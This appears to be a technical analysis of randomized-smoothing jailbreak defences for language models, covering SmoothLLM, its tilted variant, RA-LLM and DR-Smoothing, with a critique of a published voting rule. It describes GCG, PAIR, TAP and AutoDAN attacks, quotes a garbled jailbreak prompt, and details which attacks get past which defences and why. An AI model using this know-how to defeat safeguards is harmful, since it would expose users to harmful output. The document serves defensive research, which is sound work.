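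The accuracy loss also depends on how many details the task requires. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models lost almost no accuracy at a 10% typo rate when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On maths word problems, their accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% at a 70% typo rate. These noise levels are too different for a direct comparison, but even at the highest rate the OLMo models, trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points on the sentence task. A model can often judge a sentence pair from its general meaning, but misreading one quantity makes a calculation wrong. PIQA is probably more like the sentence task.

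### Why patch noise costs less than swap noise

Patch noise changes as many characters as swap noise, but the changed characters are all next to each other. In a 100-character prompt made up of five-letter words, with q = 5%, swap noise scatters five changes and damages about four words on average, while a five-character patch overlaps only one or two. The patch may wipe out a whole word, but the rest of the sentence is clean and often makes the missing word easy to guess.

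The same is true of numbers. In that prompt, swap noise hits a given three-digit number 14% of the time, and a patch overlaps it 7% of the time. A patch usually does more damage when it overlaps the number, but one wrong digit is generally enough to spoil the answer, so the patch's lower hit rate matters more. This fits the PIQA results, where patch noise lowered each model's accuracy by roughly half as many points as swap noise did.

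Clustering also helps attackers. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tests on Llama2, GCG attacks succeeded more often under patch noise than under swap noise. Switching from swap to patch at the same q therefore recovers some accuracy but loses some protection.

### Instruction following

On the instruction-following test, Robey and colleagues found that scores under the ordinary vote fell roughly linearly as the noise level q rose, so even a small amount of noise lowered them. They report that the tilted variant restores the scores.

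A simple calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose a condition depends on five characters, such as the digits of a word limit and the key letters of "at most". Swap noise leaves all five unchanged about 95% of the time at q = 1%, 90% at 2%, 77% at 5% and 59% at 10%. A prompt with three such conditions would keep all of them intact in only 46% of copies at q = 5%.

Character noise is especially likely to cause failures on formatting conditions because a program checks them literally. If the prompt requires the word "harbour" and the noisy copy contains "harb%ur", the model may use the misspelling, and the checker will mark it wrong. Six of the 100 noise characters are whitespace, so the noise can also break up a list or table that the user wanted the model to imitate. A multiple-choice quiz would not detect most of these failures.

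### The incoherency threshold

Past the incoherency threshold, the model reports a problem with the prompt instead of answering it. Robey and colleagues give an example from Llama2 with swap noise at q = 20%. The original prompt asked for a website that lets people cheat in exams, and the damaged copy began `Dev:|Bp n websiteVthVt allows users No chert on exaL`. Llama2 replied that the statement "does not make sense", and the keyword judge counted this as a jailbreak.

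The binomial sum shows why these false jailbreaks raised the measured ASR mainly with four or fewer copies. If Llama2 complains about 20% of copies and refuses the rest, two copies produce a false jailbreak 4% of the time, four copies 2.7% and ten copies 0.6%. Adding copies makes false jailbreaks less common as long as complaints are in the minority, but would make them more common if the model complained about most copies.

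With a keyword judge, too much noise therefore worsens both accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR), because the model gives useless answers to all kinds of prompts and the judge counts those given to harmful prompts as jailbreaks. Counting them is a measurement error, since the answers contain no dangerous content. With a harm judge, the ASR could keep falling as the model understood less and less, and the defender could not detect this from the ASR alone.

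Noise below the threshold can still greatly reduce accuracy. The complaints appeared at q = 20%, but on OpenBookQA both models' accuracy had already fallen to chance level at q = 5%.

### Accuracy lost and protection gained

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama2. Noise at q = 5% was enough to halve both rates, and Robey and colleagues report rates below 1% for swap noise with more than six copies. Their blog post on DebugML reports that, for Llama2, swap and insert noise brought the rate below 1% at around eight copies and q = 15%.

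That is three times the highest noise level in the multiple-choice tests. The paper's main chart has the same problem. For each model, Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of q and N, with q as high as 20%, and plotted the one with the lowest ASR. The default in the released code is q = 10%. There may be no single setting that achieves both the best ASR from one experiment and the accuracy at q = 5% from another.

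A fairer comparison is possible at q = 5%, using a separate set of attacks from the benchmark JBB-Behaviors. The attack tests used ten copies, while the PIQA scores are for swap noise and 20 copies:

| Measure | Vicuna, undefended → defended | Llama2, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA accuracy | 77.4% → 66.1% | 76.7% → 64.3% |
| GCG success | 58% → 1% | 2% → 1% |
| PAIR success | 82% → 47% | 4% → 1% |

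Character noise lowers Vicuna's accuracy by 11 points but gives it a great deal of protection. Llama2 loses 12 points and gains almost no protection on this set, because it already resisted nearly all of these attacks. The same noise would help Llama2 much more against the stronger GCG suffixes that beat it 51% of the time.

The defence reduces accuracy for every user but helps only against attack prompts. If one prompt in a thousand carried a GCG attack and the others were like PIQA questions, SmoothLLM on Vicuna would prevent about 0.6 jailbreaks per thousand prompts and lose about 113 correct answers. A jailbreak may well be worse than a hundred wrong answers about household tasks, but a defender should compare the two effects before using the defence.

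In the same experiments, a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that look like gibberish, held the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, to 1% or less on all four models tested. It also reduces accuracy less than noise does, since it doesn't alter the prompts it lets through. But it did little against PAIR, a semantic attack, which succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 47% under SmoothLLM. The strongest reason to accept the accuracy loss from noise is therefore to defend against semantic attacks, even though noise works least well against them.

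Unlike raising q, adding copies lowers the ASR without increasing the damage to each copy. The defender has to generate a response for every copy, but this adds little time when a graphics processor can run the copies together. On Vicuna with swap noise, two copies took 3.66 seconds per prompt and ten took 4.21.

### Longer prompts, code and newer models

Three quizzes and one instruction test are a narrow sample of what people ask chatbots to do. Most of the questions are short, and length may matter. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text in front of maths problems. Without noise, the longest text lowered Qwen3-30B's score only from 94.1% to 93.2% with its reasoning mode off. With an invisible character after every real one, the same text lowered its score from 43.4% to 5.2%. SmoothLLM's noise is much sparser, so the drop would be smaller, but scores on short questions may still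 not hold for long documents. Summaries might stay fairly accurate because long texts repeat information, but finding one date in a contract would be riskier.

Character noise probably reduces accuracy most on computer code. At q = 5%, swap noise has only a 13% chance of leaving a 40-character line unchanged, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. A model asked to fix a bug would see dozens of errors that the user never made. None of SmoothLLM's accuracy tests covers code.

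Newer and larger models handle damaged text better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into up to 16 tokens of questions that each model could answer correctly. Every model lost accuracy, but the larger ones lost less. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by only about 2%, even though their default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. By comparison, SmoothLLM at q = 5% damages about 23% of five-letter words.

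That suggests the old PIQA losses would shrink on current models. But *Brittlebench* deliberately kept typos out of equations, while SmoothLLM replaces digits and operators as readily as letters. Even a stronger model that can work out what "Fahrenhekt" means cannot recover a temperature that the noise has overwritten.

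## The tilted majority vote: the published rule, its results and the conflict between them

Noise can overwrite a temperature in every copy, but the user's original prompt still contains it. In the June 2024 revision of the SmoothLLM paper, Robey and colleagues added a variant that sometimes gives the model this original prompt. They report that it protects about as well as the ordinary vote and removes the accuracy loss on their instruction-following test. However, the rule they describe can't have produced the protection they report. A closely related rule could provide most of both benefits, but only with the right kind of judge.

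### The rule as printed

Robey and colleagues call the variant TiltedSmoothLLM. It changes two steps of the ordinary defence:

- The margin γ rises from 1/2 to (N−1)/N, so V is 1 only if the judge labels all N responses 1.
- If V is 0, the wrapper sends the model the unaltered prompt and returns that response, instead of choosing among the responses to the copies.

Robey and colleagues describe no change for V = 1, so the wrapper presumably still returns a random response labelled 1. With ten copies, answering the original prompt takes an eleventh query. They present the rule as an empirical trick that "tends to improve nominal performance without trading off robustness". Robey's thesis repeats the rule and its results unchanged.

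### The reported results

The robustness test used JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. It belongs to a benchmark that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, built to make jailbreak experiments comparable. Both versions of the defence used ten copies and q = 5%. Robey and colleagues don't specify the style of noise. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

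| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Ordinary vote | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| PAIR | Tilted vote | 43 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Ordinary vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GCG | Tilted vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only evidence on the tilted variant's accuracy is one sentence, in which Robey and colleagues report that it matched the undefended model on the instruction-following test at every noise level q. They give no scores for the variant and no results on PIQA, OpenBookQA or ToxiGen.

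### What the printed rule does to a working jailbreak

Take a prompt that jailbreaks the undefended model, and follow it through both branches of the rule.

- If V = 0, the noise stopped the attack in at least one copy. The wrapper returns the model's response to the unaltered prompt, which is the jailbreak.
- If V = 1, the attack succeeded in every copy. The wrapper returns one of those responses, which is also a jailbreak.

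The attack succeeds either way, whatever the noise level, the number of copies or the margin. The rule can even make matters slightly worse. If an attack fails on the original prompt but happens to succeed in all the copies, the user gets a jailbreak that the undefended model would not have produced. Let J be 1 if the response to the unaltered prompt is a jailbreak, and 0 otherwise. Then

ASR(printed rule) = P(J = 1) + P(J = 0 and V = 1).

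P(J = 1) is the success rate with no defence, so the printed rule can never do better than no defence. Robey and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows from their definitions if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and the same judge labels both the copies and the final response.

The table conflicts with this result in seven of its eight comparisons. On Vicuna, for example, the published rule should let through at least 58% of GCG attacks and 82% of PAIR attacks, but the reported rates are 0% and 43%. The exception is GCG on GPT-4, where 1% of attacks succeed with or without the defence.

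V = 0 only means that at least one of the copies didn't lead to a jailbreak, but the rule seems to be based on the idea that it marks a prompt as safe to answer. With a GCG attack, V = 0 happens because the noise has broken the suffix in a copy, while the suffix in the original prompt is still intact. The printed rule therefore gives the model the working attack more often when the noise works better.

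### Ways the table could have arisen

The most likely explanation is that the experimenters counted a success whenever V was 1, without judging the response the wrapper returned. This shortcut is harmless in the ordinary defence, because the wrapper always returns a response whose label matches V. But under the printed tilted rule, that label differs from V whenever V is 0 and the original prompt is a working jailbreak. The table would then show how often all ten copies succeeded rather than how often the user received a jailbreak.

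Under this explanation, if both votes had used the same copies, the tilted rate could never exceed the ordinary one, because ten successes out of ten are always a majority. But for PAIR on Llama2 and GCG on GPT-3.5, the rate rises from 1% under the ordinary vote to 2% under the tilted one. The explanation therefore holds only if the experimenters drew new copies for at least some of the tilted runs.

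The code that Robey and colleagues released counts differently, since it applies the judge to the returned text. But it can't have produced this table, because its threshold is fixed at 0.5 and it has no option to answer the original prompt. It also uses the keyword judge for every attack, whereas the paper used Llama Guard, a harm judge, for PAIR.

Alternatively, the paper may have the two branches the wrong way round. The experiment may have returned the response to the original prompt when V was 1, and a response labelled 0 when V was 0. An attack would then have to succeed in all ten copies and on the original prompt. The attack results would be almost the same as those from counting on V, differing only for prompts that fail against the undefended model but succeed in all ten copies, which should be rare.

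A further candidate is chance in the model's output. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak that worked once might fail when the wrapper sends the same prompt again. The accuracy results help to tell these explanations apart, because each makes a different prediction for harmless prompts, depending on the judge:

| Explanation | Reported ASR | Accuracy with a harm judge | Accuracy with a keyword judge |
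|---|---|---|---|
| Printed rule, success counted on V | Share of attacks with V = 1 | Same as undefended at every q | Still reduced by noise |
| Branches swapped in print | Share with V = 1 that also beat the undefended model | Still reduced by noise | Undefended level minus false refusals |
| Printed rule, new response to the original | Close to undefended, unless most jailbreaks fail when repeated | Close to undefended at every q | Still reduced by noise |

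A harm judge assigns 0 to nearly every response to a harmless prompt. The printed rule then returns the response to the original prompt almost every time, so the noise level makes no difference to accuracy. Robey and colleagues report this result for instruction following. With the keyword judge, the same rule perversely gives the user an undamaged answer only if the model refused at least one copy.

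Swapped branches with a keyword judge could also keep accuracy close to the undefended level, but matching it at every q would be harder. Even if the model refused only one copy in a thousand, the tilted vote over ten copies would refuse about 1% of harmless prompts, and more noise would probably cause more refusals. Counting on V with a harm judge is therefore the simplest explanation of both published findings. This explanation isn't certain, because the paper assigns a judge to each attack but none to the harmless prompts.

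Chance is a poor explanation for the attack results. For chance to explain the zero GCG successes on Vicuna, all 58 working prompts would have had to fail when the model answered them again. If each had even a 10% chance of working a second time, the probability of no successes would be about 0.2%. The PAIR experiments in Robey's thesis also ran the target models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output.

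The conflict would also remain if the wrapper returned a fixed refusal when V was 1. Nearly all of the 58 GCG attacks on Vicuna fail in some copies, so V would be 0 and the model would still answer the original prompts. Using different judges for the vote and the final score would not resolve it either, because the response returned at V = 0 is the one that counted as a jailbreak in the undefended test.

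### Later publications and code

The thesis contains no correction, and the abstract of the 2025 journal version mentions none. In that abstract, Robey and colleagues still acknowledge the trade-off, which suggests they did not think the tilted vote had removed it. In their 2024 revision, they described the variant as a first step and said there was "still room for improvement".

All four SmoothLLM authors also worked on the semantic smoothing paper by Ji and colleagues. Its abstract states that no existing defence protects against semantic attacks while avoiding unfavourable trade-offs with nominal performance. The original claim covered only instruction following, so the abstract doesn't directly contradict it, but it suggests that the four authors put little weight on that claim.

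The released SmoothLLM code includes only the ordinary majority vote. So does the independent version in PandaGuard, which has settings for the noise and the number of copies but not for the margin. Anyone who wanted to test the tilted vote would therefore have to write the code from the published description, and a faithful implementation would give no protection.

### A version of the rule that works

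The repair is to swap the branches and use a keyword judge:

1. Make N perturbed copies of the prompt, have the model answer each one, and label the responses with the keyword judge.
2. If any label is 0, meaning that the model refused at least one copy, return a refusal.
3. If every label is 1, send the model the unaltered prompt and return its response.

For a GCG attack, the noise breaks the suffix in some copies, the model refuses those copies, and the user gets a refusal. For a harmless question, the model normally answers every copy, so the user gets an answer to the question as typed. RA-LLM, a defence that randomly drops parts of the prompt, and DR-Smoothing, Lin and colleagues' disrupt-and-rectify method, use similar coherent rules.

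An attack now has to pass two tests, so that

ASR(corrected rule) = P(J = 1 and V = 1).

Under the corrected rule, an attack's success rate can't exceed either P(J = 1), its success rate without a defence, or P(V = 1), the chance that it survives the vote. The corrected rule is therefore at least as safe as the undefended model, whereas the printed rule is never safer than that model. The binomial guarantees also carry over to the corrected rule, because an attack fails whenever V = 0.

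On harmless prompts, the user gets a correct answer if the model answers the original correctly and V is 1. Damage to the copies matters only if it causes a refusal. If the model misreads 350 degrees as 850 in one copy, its answer still contains no refusal phrase, and the wrapper discards that answer. This is the main advantage over ordinary SmoothLLM, which could return the wrong answer to the user.

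The weak point is the phrase list, which also matches some helpful answers. If a user asks for a letter of apology, nearly every draft will contain "I apologize" or "Sorry". The judge labels all the copies 0, and the corrected rule refuses the request at any margin. The longer list that Robey and colleagues used for commercial models would cause more such errors, since it includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "self-care". A tilted vote makes the problem worse, because one such word in one of ten responses is enough to cause a refusal.

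### Why a harm judge can't support the corrected rule

The rule depends on telling a refusal from an ordinary answer, and a harm judge labels both of these 0. The table shows the labels for three typical prompts, assuming that the judges make no mistakes and that all the copies behave alike:

| Prompt | Responses to the copies | Keyword labels | Harm labels | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
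| Harmless question | Helpful answers | All 1 | All 0 | Answer to the original |
| GCG attack broken by the noise | Refusals | All 0 | All 0 | Refusal |
| PAIR attack that survives the noise | Harmful instructions | All 1 | All 1 | Refusal |

With a harm judge, the harmless question and the broken GCG attack produce identical labels, so no margin or other rule based on the labels alone can separate them. If the wrapper answers the original prompt when all the labels are 0, it lets the GCG attack through, but refusing in that case would mean refusing every harmless question. Ordinary SmoothLLM avoids this problem by returning a response to one of the copies, which is safe in both cases but reduces accuracy.

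The keyword judge separates those two prompts but doesn't distinguish a harmless question from a PAIR attack that survives the noise. The model complies in both cases, and the corrected rule answers the original prompt. A wrapper could use both judges and answer the original prompt only if the copies produced neither refusals nor harmful content. But a defender with a reliable harm judge could skip the copies, apply the judge to the response to the original prompt, and block anything harmful.

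Current practice depends on how reliable such judges are. Chao and colleagues compared six on 300 prompts and responses, against the majority opinion of three expert annotators. The set included 100 harmless examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones:

| Judge | Jailbreaks missed | Other responses labelled as jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 9.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama Guard | 60.9% | 9.0% |
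| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.5% | 11.6% |

Llama Guard would be a weak filter on its own, since it missed most of the jailbreaks. Llama-3-70B missed far fewer, but it wrongly flagged about one in nine of the other responses. That rate would probably be lower on everyday prompts, which seldom resemble harmful ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer judge might make fewer mistakes.

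The 64.2% error rate makes keyword matching a bad way to score attacks, but some of those errors are useful in the corrected rule. Under that rule, a helpful answer to a harmless question should get the label 1, because the label is a sign that the model was willing to answer. The best judge for measuring attack success may therefore not be the best one for the vote.

### Answering the original and tilting the vote

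TiltedSmoothLLM combines two changes that do different jobs. The earlier temperature example, with its four answers and one apology, separates them. With a keyword judge, and assuming that the model answers the undamaged question correctly, the four combinations give:

| Vote | Return a response to a copy | Answer the original if V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Correct 75% of the time | Correct every time |
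| Tilted | Apology | Refusal |

All of the gain in accuracy comes from answering the original prompt. In this example the tilt cancels that gain, because one accidental apology is enough to cause a refusal. The tilt is meant to stop attacks that succeed in most copies but not all.

Whether the tilt is worthwhile depends on how common such attacks are. If the published figures are counts of V = 1, the tilt stopped four more PAIR attacks out of 100 on Vicuna, none on GPT-4 and two on GPT-3.5. If one prompt in a thousand is a PAIR attack on Vicuna, and the model refuses each copy of a harmless prompt 1% of the time, the tilt would prevent 0.04 jailbreaks and add about 96 false refusals per thousand prompts. It would add fewer if the refusals clustered on a few prompts.

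On these figures, a majority vote that answers the original prompt looks like the better combination. The tilt would be more valuable against an attack that survives in, say, seven out of ten copies, because a majority vote with a margin of 1/2 nearly always lets such an attack through.

With the printed rule and a harm judge, the tilt instead sends more prompts to the V = 0 branch, where the model answers the original prompt. This helps in the rare cases where the judge wrongly labels a harmless answer 1, and may be why Robey and colleagues introduced the tilt. The tilt makes no difference to working attacks, because they succeed in both branches.

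JailbreakBench also contains 100 harmless requests, each on the same topic as one of the harmful ones, which would make a direct test of false refusals straightforward. For instance, the harmful request for a fake charity's business model has a harmless counterpart that asks for a description of businesses that have "illegally used charitable donations". These requests would be a hard test for a keyword judge. A good answer to that one is likely to contain the word "illegally", which includes two entries on the longer phrase list, "illegal" and "legally". Robey and colleagues report no test of the tilted vote on requests like these.

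### How much 100 prompts can show

Each cell in the results table is based on about 100 requests, so small differences are weak evidence. A result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The GCG rates under both votes lie between 0% and 3%, so they can't show which vote is safer. The largest change, from 47% to 43% for PAIR on Vicuna, could also easily be due to chance if the two runs were independent, because the standard error of the difference would be about seven points.

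The smallest numbers may not be reliable. Robey and colleagues report two different success rates for GCG on GPT-4 under the ordinary vote, with the same number of copies and the same noise level. The rate is 0% in their comparison with other defences and 3% in their comparison with the tilted vote. The other seven rates for the ordinary vote are identical in both places, so this may be a copying error rather than the result of a second run. Either way, the three-point discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between the votes.

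A separate experiment in Robey's thesis used ten copies and twice as much noise, q = 10%. The ordinary vote reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna from 88% to 39%, so 44% of the working attacks survived. At q = 5%, 57% survived under the ordinary vote and 52% under the tilted one. Doubling the noise seems to have stopped more attacks than tilting the vote did, although the two experiments used different attack prompts. At q = 10%, GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 56% to 5%, which is worse than the 1% at q = 5% and again shows how much results from tests of this size can vary.

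Under both the ordinary and the tilted vote, the reported PAIR rates on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are between 25 and 66 points below the undefended rates. Chance can't account for gaps of that size. But the table can't establish that the two votes differ in robustness, or that the user of a tilted defence would actually get this protection.

### Copies of a semantic attack tend to succeed or fail together

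If the experimenters did count successes on V, the similarity between the two votes' results is informative. The ordinary vote requires at least six of the ten copies to succeed, and the tilted vote requires all ten. Suppose each of the 82 working PAIR prompts on Vicuna had the same chance p of succeeding in any one copy. For 47 of them to get past the ordinary vote, p would have to be about 0.58. All ten copies would then succeed only 0.4% of the time, so the tilted vote should have let through less than one prompt, but the reported number was 43.

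The prompts must therefore have differed greatly. Roughly half of the working attacks succeeded in every copy, and most of the others succeeded in five or fewer. If the two votes used the same copies, only four prompts had six to nine successes. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 0.7 produces a much less sharp split. Under that distribution, the tilted vote lets through about a quarter as many attacks as the majority vote.

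Such a split is plausible for PAIR. If a story gets past the model's refusal training once, it may well do so in all ten copies, because light noise leaves it readable. A more fragile prompt may fail in most of them. The judge also contributes to the split. Llama Guard missed 47% of jailbreaks in the 100-response comparison in Robey's thesis. If it had missed copies independently at that rate, it would have given all ten copies the label 1 only about 0.2% of the time, even when all ten were successful jailbreaks. Its misses must also have clustered by prompt, which makes sense because a prompt counted as a working attack only if Llama Guard had flagged the response to the original.

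If copies succeed or fail together, neither a stricter margin nor a larger N will stop many more semantic attacks, because both help only when at least a few copies behave differently from the rest. To stop the attacks that get through all ten copies, a defender would have to change what the noise does to the prompt or add another kind of check.

A programming error could also have produced these figures. If the margin had been left at 1/2, the tilted results would be a second run of the ordinary vote, with small differences in both directions. That would fit the table at least as well, including the two cells in which the tilted rate is higher, and the results would not be evidence about clustering. The number of successful copies for each prompt would distinguish the two explanations, but Robey and colleagues published only the overall rates.

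## Experiments with votes that decide whether to answer the original prompt

Some wrappers, including the corrected tilted rule, use the copies only to decide whether to answer or refuse the original prompt. On harmless prompts, they lose accuracy only through false refusals, so the loss shows the effect of the refusal threshold alone. In SmoothLLM, refusals and misread prompts both lower accuracy, so the score doesn't separate their effects.

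### RA-LLM's rule

The corrected form of the tilted rule had a close relative a year before the tilted rule appeared. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, proposed a wrapper called RA-LLM that works as follows:

1. The model answers the unaltered prompt. If the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", the wrapper rejects the prompt.
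2. Otherwise the wrapper makes n copies, deletes a random share p of the tokens from each, and has the model start a response to every copy.
3. If more than a share t of those responses contain a refusal phrase, the wrapper rejects the prompt. If not, it returns the response from step 1.

The defaults are n = 20, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2. The model writes only the first ten tokens of each response to a copy, because refusals usually come at the start. This limit also reduces one drawback of keyword judges, since the word "illegal" late in a helpful answer to a copy can't cause a refusal, although a letter that opens with an apology still can.

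The threshold is slightly ambiguous. "More than 20%" of 20 copies means at least five refusals, but Cao and colleagues describe a program in their appendix on running time that stops and rejects the prompt at four.

With t = 0, RA-LLM rejects a prompt after a single refusal, which makes it the same as the corrected tilted vote. Cao and colleagues called this setting too extreme. Their example is "Do you like apples?", which random deletion can turn into "Do you apples?". The model may then reply that it can't answer, using words that match the list of refusal phrases.

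If the copies of a prompt behave independently, the chance that RA-LLM rejects it with n = 20 is as follows:

| Refusals needed | 1% of copies refused | 5% refused | 20% refused | 50% refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (t = 0) | 18% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 (t = 0.2) | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 37% | 99% |
| 8 (t = 0.35) | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 3% | 87% |
| 10 (majority vote) | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 59% |

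Harmless prompts should mostly fall in the two left-hand columns and attacks in the two right-hand columns. The default threshold stops nearly all attacks that fail in half of their copies, and it blocks very few harmless prompts. The strict rule is clearly better only against attacks that fail in a small minority of copies. Adding copies makes the rule stricter at t = 0, but at t = 0.2 it mainly improves the estimate of the share refused.

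Cao and colleagues prove that RA-LLM rejects an attack if the model would refuse a padded version of the bare request at a rate above t + c, where c is the chance that at least one of the attacker's tokens survives the deletion. With p = 0.3, a single added token survives 70% of the time, so the required rate is 90%. With two added tokens, c is above 0.91 and the required rate is more than 100%. At the default settings, the theorem therefore covers only one-token attacks. GCG suffixes commonly have about 20 tokens, so the evidence that RA-LLM works against them is all experimental.

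### How RA-LLM performed

Cao and colleagues tested two open-weight chat models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Guanaco. They used GCG to build 150 working attacks, and also tried TAP, in which a second language model refines a jailbreak through a branching search, and AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The success rates without and with the defence were:

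| Attack | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, a new suffix for each request | 98.7% → 10.7% | 96.0% → 6.7% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 83.3% → 11.3% | 78.7% → 8.7% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreaks | 98.7% → 12.0% | 94.7% → 9.3% |
| TAP | 98.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 12.7% |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% → 42.0% | 98.7% → 16.7% |

The handwritten prompts and TAP are semantic attacks, and RA-LLM did much better against them than SmoothLLM did against PAIR. Deleting 30% of the tokens is far heavier noise than changing 5% of the characters, but a defender can use it because the user never sees the responses to the copies. AutoDAN, a fluent attack, still succeeded 42% of the time on Vicuna.

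A response counts as a success if it is meaningful and contains no refusal phrase, so the true success rates may be lower both with and without the defence.

The test on harmless prompts used 150 questions that people had typed into Bing and measured the benign answering rate, the share of questions that don't get a refusal. The rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna, which is one extra refusal, and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco, which is five. On GPT-3.5 it stayed at 99.3%, while the success rate of the handwritten jailbreaks fell from 82% to 8%.

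Those losses are small, but one refusal in 150 is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%. Search questions are also an easy test, since few of them come close to a forbidden subject. A question about the history of poisons might well look more suspicious with a third of its words missing.

The same experiments also tested a simpler defence that uses no copies and has a harm judge read the model's response. When Vicuna judged its own output, GCG succeeded 22.7% of the time and only 68.7% of the harmless questions got an answer. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the figures were 8.0% and 90.0%. In 2023, then, the vote did much better on harmless questions and about as well on attacks as the stronger judge, but judges may have improved in the three years since.

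RA-LLM would be slower in normal use than it was in the tests. On Vicuna it added 3.93 seconds to an average response of 20.97 seconds, but the tests used only attack prompts, which the program can reject after a few refusals. It has to run at least 17 of the 20 copies before it can accept a harmless prompt. Running all 20 added 9.26 seconds, which is probably closer to the delay an ordinary user would see.

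Cao and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the defence itself. Repeating the adversarial text several times made it less effective, even on the undefended model. TAP and AutoDAN found no working prompts when they ran directly against RA-LLM, and a version of GCG that deleted tokens at random while it searched never converged. The defended model gives every rejected prompt the same refusal, and Cao and colleagues suspect that this left the search methods without feedback to guide them. These failures may therefore be due more to weaknesses in the attacks than to the strength of the defence.

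### What moving the threshold did

On Vicuna, Cao and colleagues varied one setting at a time. A higher deletion share p reduced attack success but also significantly lowered the benign answering rate. Setting t too low also made the wrapper reject harmless questions, and setting it very high let most attacks through. Cutting n to 15 or 10 made little difference. They published these results only as curves, without exact values, including for t = 0.

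The one change reported with numbers is raising t from 0.2 to 0.35. This brought the benign answering rate on Vicuna back to the undefended 99.3%, and GCG's success rose from 10.7% to 15.3%. The looser threshold recovered one benign question out of 150 and let through seven more attacks out of 150. If one prompt in a thousand is a GCG attack, that means about seven fewer false refusals and 0.05 more jailbreaks per thousand prompts. Many operators would accept that exchange, but the estimate of seven fewer refusals is based on a single question.

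If both settings used the same copies, the counts mean that 16 of the 148 attacks that worked on the undefended model drew at most four refusals from 20 copies, seven drew five to seven, and 125 drew eight or more. The choice between 0.2 and 0.35 would then affect only seven attacks. The strict rule could also have stopped any of the 16 that drew at least one refusal.

Part of the conflict between false refusals and safety comes from the phrase list, which doesn't distinguish "I won't help with that" from "I don't understand the question". Random deletion often produces the second kind of response. Cao and colleagues suggest training models to begin safety refusals with a special token, so that the wrapper could ignore responses that only express confusion. This would allow a lower threshold at the same rate of false refusals, but they left it for future work.

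### DR-Smoothing

DR-Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a repair step before the vote. The wrapper changes some characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy as normal text with paraphrasing operations taken from semantic smoothing. The model answers the rewritten copies, and a judge labels each response 1 for acceptance or 0 for refusal. If more than half are labelled 1, the user gets the model's response to the original prompt. Otherwise the wrapper returns a randomly chosen response from those labelled 0.

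One version picks the rewriting operation at random. In the other, a small neural network picks it for each prompt, after training that rewarded both blocked attacks and good answers to harmless prompts. The tests compared these with other defences on four models. Results for two of them are below, with attack success in per cent and accuracy on 541 instruction-following prompts:

| Defence | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: accuracy | Qwen2.5: GCG | Qwen2.5: PAIR | Qwen2.5: accuracy |
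|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 32 | 61.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 24 | 31.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 6 | 34.4 |
| DR-Smoothing, random | 3.4 | 36 | 30.5 | 3.1 | 20 | 52.4 |
| DR-Smoothing, trained | 0 | 20 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 10 | 58.0 |

The trained version also kept most of the other two models' accuracy, with 33.6% against 36.6% on Llama-2 and 61.2% against 63.2% on GPT-3.5. It was weaker against AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 38% on Vicuna and from 64% to 31% on GPT-3.5, but from 31% to 1% on Llama-2. When PAIR revised its prompts against the defended model, its success rate against the trained version rose by no more than four percentage points on any of the four models.

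SmoothLLM roughly halved accuracy on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 in these tests, which agrees with the steep losses on instruction following that Robey and colleagues reported. DR-Smoothing's small losses look impressive by comparison, but they probably do not come from answering the original prompt.

### What DR-Smoothing returned to the user

If every accepted prompt gets the model's usual answer, false refusals explain the whole loss of accuracy. For the random version on Vicuna, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 30.5%, so the wrapper would have had to refuse about a fifth of the instructions that the model could follow. The majority vote refuses an instruction only if the model refuses at least half of its copies. That is hard to believe for so many of these instructions, which are requests such as writing a letter, all in lower case, that urges a friend to vote.

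The choice of judge is a better explanation for the lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues allow either a keyword judge or a language model that scores harmfulness, and don't specify which they used for the harmless prompts. If they used a harm judge, the vote on a harmless question would come out as "refuse", and the wrapper would return a helpful answer to a rewritten copy. The wrapper would then hardly ever answer the original, and the lost accuracy would come from the rewriting. A worked example in the paper fits this reading, since it marks the response to a damaged copy of the lower-case letter request as failing the test and the response to a rewritten copy as passing.

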